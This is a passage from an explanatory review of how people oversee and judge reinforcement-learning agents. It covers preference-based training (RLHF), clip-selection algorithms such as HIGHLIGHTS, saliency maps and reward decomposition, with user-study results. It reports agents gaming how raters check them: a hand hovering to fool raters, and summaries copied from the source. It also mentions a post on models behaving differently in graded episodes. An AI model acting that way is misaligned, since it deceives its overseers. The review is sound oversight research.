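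The developers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to estimate depth. This is good evidence that the presentation was at fault, and that changing what raters see can change what an agent learns. The post doesn't give the share of real grasps before or after the change, so it is not clear how well the lines worked. The lines also fixed only an ambiguity that someone had already noticed. They would not expose a hand that touches the object but grips it too weakly to lift it, which somebody would have to discover separately.

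The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters also can't see torque on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That is reasonable in a test of the method, but the owner of a real robot has to pay for worn-out motors even if raters can't see the strain. In 2024, researchers developed a formal theory of what raters cannot see, and in 2025, researchers tested how viewing interfaces change the preferences people state.

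### From clips to text

The training loop does not require video. In Wiblin's July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei gave holding a conversation and being a good personal assistant as examples of goals too complex to program by hand. He also mentioned an unsolved problem: "you don't want AI systems tricking you."

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to predict text. Contractors picked the best of four passages instead of the better of two clips. The researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing, because a model trained only to please raters on style could become incoherent. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a more positive or more vividly descriptive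 style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's about 86% of the time.

Training the summarization models took 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Contractors preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some contractors may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. This is a milder problem than the hovering hand because copied sentences are usually accurate, but it also shows how an agent's behavior can come to fit the way raters check it. The researchers also warn against testing a model with the same contractors whose choices trained it, because a high score might only mean that the model fits their habits. Similarly, raters using the original camera view would have approved the hovering hand.

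Raters' standards can also shift during a long project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a check for this. The team retrained its reward model as it collected more comparisons, and in most batches it included comparisons between summaries from a fixed model and human-written ones. A change in how often raters preferred the model's summaries would suggest that their criteria had shifted.

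The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training an agent to score well on a reward function learned from raters' choices. OpenAI used it on ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and on a model released a few days earlier. Commenters on Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagree about whether ChatGPT succeeded more because of this training or because its chat window was free and convenient.

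Human choices now appear to be only part of the training signal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the recent improvement in software design to training on tasks that a program can check. It also says that using models to grade other models' work is apparently standard practice. The post's evidence is partly secondhand.

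## Choosing which moments of behavior to show, from 2018

Christiano and colleagues chose clips from which a reward predictor could learn a person's preferences. In 2018, Amir and Amir instead chose clips to teach people about an agent. They saw little point in showing people the whole recording, because much of it is dull, such as an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects the few moments where the agent's choice of action matters most.

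### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

The algorithm measures the importance of a moment by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions a that the agent could take in situation s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The user sets the number of clips in the summary, which was five in the experiments. The algorithm then runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of each moment. It adds moments until the summary is full, then replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. Each clip lasts 40 steps, with 29 before the important moment and 10 after it to provide context. After selecting a moment, the algorithm skips the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap.

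Suppose a delivery robot meets the following five situations in order, and the budget is two clips. The Q-values are invented.

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sidewalk | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Curb with a van turning in | 45 | −55 | 100 |
| Curb with a car turning in | 44 | −46 | 90 |
| Dog on a leash across the sidewalk | 47 | 7 | 40 |
| Glass bus shelter that the robot can't detect | 50 | 49 | 1 |

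The empty sidewalk and the van fill the two places. The car then replaces the empty sidewalk, and the dog is left out because 40 is less than 90. The viewer sees two clips of a vehicle at a curb, and the second adds little to the first.

Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to make summaries more diverse. It compares each new moment with the most similar one in the summary instead of the least important one. It now compares the car with the van and leaves the car out, then compares the dog with the empty sidewalk and puts the dog in its place, so the viewer sees the van and the dog. This result depends on the order of events. If the robot had met both curbs first, they would have filled both places, and the dog could not have replaced either.

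Neither version shows the bus shelter, because the robot's own Q-values make it look unimportant.

### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man and differed only in how long they had trained.

| Training games | Average score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,262 |
| 400 | 2,732 |
| 2,000 | 3,826 |

In the first experiment, 40 people compared summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each right answer. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents from HIGHLIGHTS clips, from random clips, and from the first five clips of each agent's play, which represent what people see if they watch an agent until they run out of time. In the second experiment, 48 people did the same with HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

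The results are odds ratios, which compare the number of right answers per wrong answer for two kinds of clips. If half the people chose correctly with one kind, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 70% chose correctly with the other, and 12.09 would mean about 92%.

| Clips compared | People | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 40 | 12.09 |
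| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

The advantage over random clips is a more useful result than the advantage over the first five clips, which few people would consider a fair sample. In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games, but when the researchers pooled both experiments, it was significant for all three pairs. Diversity helped with the hardest pair, the two weakest agents, and made no significant difference to the others. In that pair, the weaker agent's diverse summary showed a ghost catching it, and many people gave this as their reason for choosing the other agent.

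The first clips hurt participants' judgments most when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect this is because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the other agent's. The first clips didn't show the strongest agent's skill at leading ghosts along and then eating a power pellet, which let it eat the ghosts. Someone who judges a robot from the first few minutes of an unedited demonstration could make the same mistake.

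People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair of agents, where they also chose correctly more often, and on the easiest pair, where they didn't. Confidence was somewhat informative in the first experiment, where people felt less sure with the first clips than with HIGHLIGHTS on two of the three pairs. But an official who feels sure after watching five clips can't assume that the clips were well chosen.

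### Critical states and taking control

Huang and colleagues published a similar idea in the same year for people who supervise robots. They call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a small number of actions there, and they define this in two ways. Under the first definition, the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice is, must fall below a threshold. Under the second, the best action's Q-value must exceed the average over all actions by more than a threshold. They trained their agents to act as randomly as possible while still earning reward, so that an agent would be decisive only where its choice mattered. The Q-value definition proved more reliable in practice.

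The supervisor compares the robot's critical states with her own. If she thinks a moment is critical and has seen the robot handle a similar one, she can leave the robot alone. If nothing similar appeared among the robot's critical states, she should take over. This makes the summary's omissions useful to her, but only if she notices them.

The researchers tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using hand-picked sets of critical states. One set was correct. Others contained a wrong action, included moments that didn't matter, or left out a kind of moment that did, such as a ball arriving from above. A sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who had seen a wrong action trusted the policy significantly less than those who had seen the correct set, and were less willing to deploy it. Leaving out an important kind of moment had no significant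 effect on trust. People in the groups with missing or unnecessary states tended to take control more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who had seen the policy handle a critical moment correctly still took control in a similar one.

If a robot can't detect glass, the only sign would be that glass walls are missing from its list of critical states. Viewers in the Pong study reacted much less to omissions than to visible mistakes, so people could overlook the robot's problem with the bus shelter. Pong is simple enough that viewers may have assumed the policy could cope with whatever they hadn't seen.

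The driving study split 60 people into three groups, which saw critical states, random states or a continuous minute of driving. For each of the two policies, the researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 moments, sorted them into ten clusters of similar situations and showed the most critical moment from each. People then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of them critical. Only the group that saw critical states gave higher ratings for the worse policy, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly (p = 0.1).

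I see two reasons for caution. First, the worse policy crashed only about 9% more often than the better one (once every 640 steps, compared with once every 700). The researchers preferred the better policy because the other failed in some simple situations, but it isn't obvious how much more often a supervisor should take over because of that. Second, although the people who saw critical states distinguished better between the policies, they were less likely than the other groups, including those who saw random moments, to take control from either policy, including the worse one.

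### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which makes it less useful for choosing between two. Good agents often have the same important moments and handle them the same way. Two delivery robots that both brake for the van would have nearly identical summaries even if they drove very differently everywhere else. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell how either robot would handle the ones shown for the other.

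*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents an algorithm that looks for moments when two agents would act differently. One agent leads, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other would have done. When their choices differ, the second agent acts on its own for a few steps (five in Frogger), then returns to the point where they differed and follows the leader again. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

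Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may pass a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks a disagreement by where it leads:

importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, with each agent's estimates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents rate the leader's last state 0.9 and 0.7 and the other agent's last state 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The viewer sees both agents on one screen, starting from the same situation.

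In the first experiment, 74 people chose the better of two Frogger players. The best player averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled even when one player scored twice as much as the other. Many thought the best player was indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs, but again they were not significantly more confident.

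The second experiment was less convincing. In it, 45 people judged which of two simulated highway drivers had more of a given trait. Disagreements helped significantly in one of the two comparisons, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that improvement to chance, because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one driver happened to show it in the bottom lane.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in Frogger came from choosing disagreements. The new summaries showed both agents on one screen in the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched two separate videos. A side-by-side view of randomly chosen situations might have helped too. The city official would also need two rival companies to let somebody run their robots in the same simulation. If neither robot can detect glass, both will drive toward the shelter, and the algorithm will find no disagreement to show.

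### How viewers generalize from clips

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compared the two ways of generalizing mentioned earlier: matching each new situation to a similar clip, and working out the agent's goal. The researchers wrote a program for each approach, then chose the examples from which that program could best reconstruct the agent's policy. A summary chosen for one approach usually worked badly for the other. The researchers also tested the programs on questions about a simulated HIV patient, which they later asked people. The programs predicted the agent's choice of treatment 67% to 78% of the time from summaries chosen for their own approach, and 33% of the time from summaries chosen for the other.

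The researchers then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions from one of the two summaries. About half saw the simulated patient's blood-test results, under disguised names, and predicted which of four treatments the agent would pick. In this unfamiliar setting, 78% of people described matching each case to a similar example, and only one person described working out a goal. People in this group predicted 45% of treatments correctly from a summary designed for matching and 33% from one designed for inferring goals, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

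The others predicted how an agent would move around a grid of colored tiles. The choice of summary made no difference (38% against 37% correct, with 20% expected from guessing). How people approached the task seemed to matter more. Those who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described matching. These groups had only 20 and 11 people. People also chose their own approach, so the first group may have been better at the task anyway. Some participants decided the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by color.

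There may therefore be no single best set of clips, even for one agent. The official may have five clips that suit viewers who know what the robot is trying to do, but show them to a committee that instead matches each new street to the most similar clip.

### Selections that mislead

The most direct test of how selection distorts judgment is *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019), which trained three Frogger players with different strengths. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it averaged level 2.0. The third was trained with an enormous penalty for drowning, so it never entered the river and never got past level 1.

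The researchers made 11 kinds of summary of each player, most with four clips of about five seconds. They analyzed answers from 77 people, each of whom saw six kinds. Viewers rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve. The scores below measure how far the viewers' ratings of the three players were from the players' actual results, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (as far off as possible). The scores depend on how the researchers converted ratings into proportions, so their order is more meaningful than their exact size.

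| Moments in the summary | Error on levels reached | Error on need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Difficult only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favorable, half difficult | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long clip, from difficulty to success | 0.12 | 0.02 |

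Viewers who saw only frequent moments judged accurately how far the players would get, but not which ones needed help. Showing only rare moments had the reverse effect. An even mix worked well for both questions, which supports combining frequent and rare moments. More variety did not help. Sequeira and Gervasio think the summary with one clip of each kind confused people. Half of its clips showed rare situations or an agent unsure of what to do. The type of summary had no significant effect on confidence by the study's standard, although people were most confident after the single long clip and least confident after the most varied summary.

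Sequeira and Gervasio also report that none of the summaries conveyed where the player that avoided the river needed practice, but this conclusion is less secure. They measured the need for practice in each part of the game by how often the player died there. This player never died in the river because it never went in, so a perceptive viewer who answered "the river" would have been counted as wrong.

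Favorable clips alone caused only moderate errors, but this result may not apply to sellers who show only successes, because viewers saw favorable clips of all three players side by side. A seller gains much more by showing its own robot's best moments next to ordinary footage of a rival's, and none of the experiments above tested that. The viewers also thought they were watching human players, so they might have had different expectations of software.

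Even an honest clip of a failure can give different impressions depending on the type of failure and where the clip ends. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched a robot pick up and place objects, then bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Dropping an object or freezing lowered the robot's perceived reliability more than picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place, and viewers even mistook some of these latter errors for successes. A success right after a failure had the same effect on perceived reliability as a success with no failure before it. An editor who wants to seem candid could therefore include a failure, preferably one where the robot smoothly puts an object in the wrong place, and continue the clip until the robot succeeds.

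*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) proposes that makers of robot videos disclose how they produced them. Its experiment concerns disclosure of computer-generated images and of remote control by a person. Both can seriously deceive viewers, but a video that uses neither could still be the best of 50 takes.

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing measures of overall performance alongside the clips, and some viewers want that too. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 13 participants asked for the robot's real success rate or examples of its failures on the task, and 8 wanted to watch it try repeatedly. A success rate is harder to manipulate than a set of clips, as long as someone other than the seller chooses the trials.

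### Where the importance scores come from

The formula for importance has a large effect on what viewers see. HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst action's value from the best, Huang and colleagues subtract the average, and Amitai and Amir subtract the second-best when they use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. Suppose a robot has three possible actions in each of these situations:

| Situation | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second-best |
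|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk beside a busy road | 50, 49, −100 | 150 | 50.3 | 1 |
| Fork where only one path is open | 50, 10, 10 | 40 | 26.7 | 40 |

The −100 is for swerving into traffic. The first two formulas rank the busy road above the fork, even though no competent robot would consider swerving, so they could fill a summary with uneventful trips beside traffic. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness of their measure, which gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. The third formula ranks the fork higher.

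*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that gaps like these also "tend to highlight *extreme* policy behavior," which suits high-stakes uses but not a viewer who wants to know how the agent usually behaves. An event that happens in one of 50 simulated games can take up a fifth of a five-clip summary. The players' explanations show how much one event can influence people's judgments. Seeing a ghost catch the weakest Pac-Man player led people to the right answer, but seeing the best Frogger player hop between logs led them to the wrong one. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that moments with a wide gap are not necessarily the ones an agent should aim for, so a summary made of them may reveal little about the agent's plan.

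A more basic problem, as with the bus shelter, is that a poorly trained agent may have wrong Q-values, so the algorithm skips the moments a person would most want to see. This may have happened in the Pac-Man experiment, where people found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than random clips only for the strongest agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate, but also that those agents had fewer skills to show, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If inaccurate Q-values were the cause, HIGHLIGHTS works worst for the agents that most need checking.

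Amir and Amir propose combining the estimates of several agents. That should help with gaps in one agent's training, but less with a fault that all the agents share, such as sensors that miss glass. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) instead suggest having many people each program their own strategy for the same task. The situations that their programs treat differently would show what people consider worth distinguishing. This takes more work, but a person would probably think of a glass wall even if every agent's sensors missed it.

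Several newer methods choose clips by what the viewer would learn from them rather than by how much is at stake. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), criticizes selection by Q-values or entropy for ignoring what people already believe. Its method picks demonstrations using an estimate of the viewer's beliefs about the agent's reward, which it updates after each choice. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) is about people who must decide when to stop an agent. Its method trains a group of neural networks only on the clips in a possible summary, then scores the summary by how well those networks estimate the agent's Q-values in situations outside those clips. Both methods rely on a computer model of the viewer,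 and Lage and colleagues' results are a reason to check such models against real people.

A similar approach can work while the agent is operating. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes software that selects which readings to highlight for a person supervising drones, based on where the person has looked. In one example, it stops highlighting a dangerous wind speed that the supervisor already knows about. A fixed rule to highlight every danger for five seconds might have distracted the supervisor from noticing that a failed rotor had recovered. So far the supervisors have been simulated.

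Most of this research concerns a single agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight works on critical states and only two on comparing policies. Teams of agents are harder to summarize because a clip of one robot may not show how it coordinates with the others. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries designed to show this coordination. The 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with an older kind of diagram. They only slightly preferred the new summaries, perhaps because the older layout looked familiar.

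Agents built on language models pose another problem because they typically don't have a Q-value for each possible action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) looks for important moments in long programming sessions by starting from places where a real user objected to something the agent had done. It traces each objection back to the decision that caused it, then searches the rest of the session for other decisions that the agent should have left to the user. A decision can be important by this standard even if the agent's own estimates didn't indicate that it was.

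## Adding explanations to the footage, 2018 to 2025

Even well-chosen clips leave viewers to guess why an agent acted as it did. A clip of a delivery robot waiting at a curb looks the same whether the robot is reacting to a van or to a painted line on the road, so viewers can't tell whether it would wait at a curb with a van but no line. Researchers have therefore tried adding explanations to the footage. A saliency map is a colored overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influence the agent. Reward decomposition divides the reward an agent expects from an action by goal, such as arriving on time or avoiding collisions. Text explanations describe the agent's behavior or its supposed reasons.

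An explanation can improve viewers' judgment of an agent by supplying facts the footage lacks. It can also make the agent seem more sensible without telling viewers anything true about it, and they may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

### Saliency maps and a planted cue

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring the game screen one small patch at a time. If blurring a patch greatly changes how the agent scores its possible actions, the patch is important. Its saliency is half the sum, over all actions, of the squared change:

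S = ½ Σ (score before blurring − score after blurring)²

Suppose an agent scores left, right and stay at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so S is 1.25. Blurring an empty corner changes only the score for right, to 1.1, so S is 0.005. The overlay marks the ball brightly and the corner hardly at all. The overlay doesn't show that the ball made the agent favor left, because the formula adds up the changes for all actions and ignores their direction.

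To test whether saliency maps can expose a bad strategy, the researchers trained an agent to copy an expert agent, after adding pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move. A control agent had the same training with random pixels in that spot. Both reached at least human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them. They then showed 31 students both agents playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, watched the same videos with saliency maps, and answered again.

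| Agent judged more robust | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The maps are the likelier cause, though some of the change could come from watching twice, since everyone saw the plain videos first. With the maps, 67.7% of the students correctly said the first agent relied mainly on the hint pixels.

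The planted cue was unusually easy to interpret because the hints appeared in a separate part of the screen, where a good player would have no reason to look. But if a robot brakes for a van's shadow instead of the van, the overlay will highlight the area beside the van, and viewers may well approve.

### Saliency maps on chosen and random clips

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested saliency maps on agents with more ordinary differences. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man players: one on the normal score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one given an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They split 133 people into four groups, and everyone saw five clips of each player. Two groups saw clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw random clips. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps.

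Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each player's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each of three pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better player | Average object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
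| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made a large difference. People who saw random clips without saliency maps did little better than guessing when choosing the better player, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved results on both tasks. Saliency maps may have helped people with random clips choose between players (p = 0.062), but they added almost nothing to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

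The maps may even have done harm. Among people who saw random clips, the object score was half as high with maps as without. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, which implies about 0.035 for a test in the opposite direction. This was one of many comparisons, so it suggests harm but doesn't establish it.

The maps did show some promise in helping people describe the players' strategies in writing. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because the maps helped people notice that the players relied on the area right around Pac-Man.

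Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when justifying their answers. The highlights moved quickly, and some people misread them. In pilot studies, some viewers thought that an agent whose highlights were spread across the screen was good because it considered more information, but it had not yet learned what mattered. Participants with training in AI seemed to get more out of the maps, but each group had only four or five of them. These problems are consistent with a study by Towers and colleagues, in which participants did no better than chance at identifying an agent's goal from a saliency image.

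### Stories that experiments seldom check

Experts also build stories on saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. From the video, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. The saliency maps showed that, while setting up the shot, the agent paid little attention to the ball or anything else except its own paddle. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was predictable. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a match against a different opponent, which would have tested it.

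Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. Breakout agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel lights up on the map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the claim that it had learned to aim at tunnels was too general.

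In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers reset the score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's performance to differing degrees, usually because it died early, but the map kept highlighting the score in much the same way. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how.

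When the researchers watched for themselves, enemies close to the player also seemed to light up more. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was practically zero, between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

There are some good replies to this criticism. Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps against a known answer by planting a cue, and the maps identified the hint pixels in all three games they tried. Huber and colleagues checked that their maps depended on what the network had learned, but found that the maps barely distinguished between some actions. Atrey and colleagues used their own agents, so the tunnel result does not prove that earlier researchers were wrong about theirs, though it does show that a map fitting an explanation of an agent's behavior is weak evidence for that explanation.

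Atrey and colleagues accept saliency maps as a source of ideas to test. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way when a Ms. Pac-Man agent kept running into ghosts. The maps suggested that the agent wasn't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the reward function and noticed that it didn't penalize the agent for being caught.

### Splitting the reward into goals

Reward decomposition avoids part of this problem because its numbers enter directly into the agent's decision. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each goal, adds them up for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot has two goals and expects the following rewards at a curb:

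| Action | Arriving on time | Avoiding collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van | 40 | −2 | 38 |
| Cross now | 48 | −30 | 18 |

The separate values show that the robot gives up 8 points of punctuality to avoid 28 points of expected collision penalty, whereas an ordinary Q-value would show only that waiting is 20 points better. However, someone has to divide the reward into meaningful goals before training, so this method can't explain an existing agent.

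Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the method with 127 people who judged four simulated highway drivers and 159 others who judged three Ms. Pac-Man players. Participants compared pairs of goals, such as speeding up and changing lanes, and said which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. As in Huber and colleagues' study, four groups saw either HIGHLIGHTS or random moments, with or without the explanation, a bar chart of the expected rewards.

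People with bar charts were significantly more accurate in both the highway game (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Without the charts, HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better than random clips in Ms. Pac-Man but not in the highway game. With the charts, the choice of clips made no significant difference overall.

Huber and colleagues had found the opposite, that the clips mattered more than the explanation. The results probably differ because the charts came close to stating the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. The clips might again have helped more if participants had been asked which agent plays better.

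One driver, called Fast and Furious, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of people who correctly said that it put speed first:

| | Videos without charts | Still images with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 55% |

Without charts, people did worse than guessing, perhaps because a car driving fast in traffic has to keep changing lanes. The footage was misleading, and the chart supplied a fact that could correct that impression. Almost half of the best group still got the answer wrong. The Ms. Pac-Man player that valued blue ghosts most was even harder to judge, and no group was right more than 31% of the time.

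The groups with charts saw still images, while the others watched videos. The stills lacked context but gave people time to study one moment, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the charts. People who saw the charts were more accurate than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but no more confident or satisfied.

If a summary included the glass bus shelter, viewers would see the robot's fault immediately, because the chart would show almost no expected collision cost beside an image of the glass.

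### Diagrams, forces and words

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several explanations of a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a planner, which had learned the usual order of steps from people, with a model that chose the next step based on the forces on its gripper. Those forces are hard to see on video, including the downward push on the cap that can unlock the bottle.

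The experiment had 150 participants in five groups. All watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw the planner's steps as a live diagram, the gripper's forces as a live color display, or both. The fifth group read a short summary after the video, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each. Participants then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle, from 0 to 100. Finally, they watched a new video without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

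| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner diagram | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Diagram and force display | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The diagram raised both trust and prediction accuracy, with or without the force display. The force display alone had no significant effect on either. The text group predicted the robot's actions better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.036) but had the lowest trust of any group. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but this result is a good reason to keep the two separate, since a person can know what a robot will do next and still doubt that it will open the bottle.

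Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons per outcome. At a stricter threshold of 0.005, the only significant results would be the improvements in prediction from the diagram alone (p = 0.004) and from the diagram with the force display (p = 0.002). None of the differences in trust would be significant.

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that summary text is not an effective way to gain trust. Their experiment doesn't show that words are worse than diagrams, because the text was also shorter and came after the action. It also doesn't show that more trust was better, because the groups had seen the same success and the same failure, and the researchers didn't compare the trust ratings with how often the robot opened that bottle. The diagram that people found reassuring was the planner's, even though the force model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock when each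 controlled the robot alone.

Explanations may raise trust most when a robot performs poorly. The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a robot searched a town for danger and advised a person when to wear protective gear. Explanations in words increased trust when the robot's ability was low and had no significant effect when it was high. A company with a poor robot would therefore have the most to gain from adding explanations. The added trust could still be harmless, since a weak robot that reports its confidence helps people decide which advice to follow.

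The effect on trust may not last. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that after several trials, people who had received an explanation trusted the robot no more than people who had not. A second task also revealed changes in trust that did not appear in participants' survey answers. A single rating after a short video, as in the bottle experiment, may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will supervise a robot after a month.

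### Text summaries of a whole policy

Those explanations concerned particular actions or attempts. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to describe an agent's general behavior. A program turned 50 complete games into text, recording what the agent saw, what it did and how much reward it had collected. GPT-4 Turbo then summarized the patterns.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points. Some of the points they rejected may have been true, because the model had evidence from far more games. Others were probably made up, such as the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

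A study with 192 participants used agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. After watching two minutes of full games, 75.5% of participants said the text summary was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent's overall behavior. When participants had to match a summary to one of three short recordings, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. For the agent that could see only nearby squares, participants who had read the text were significantly more confident.

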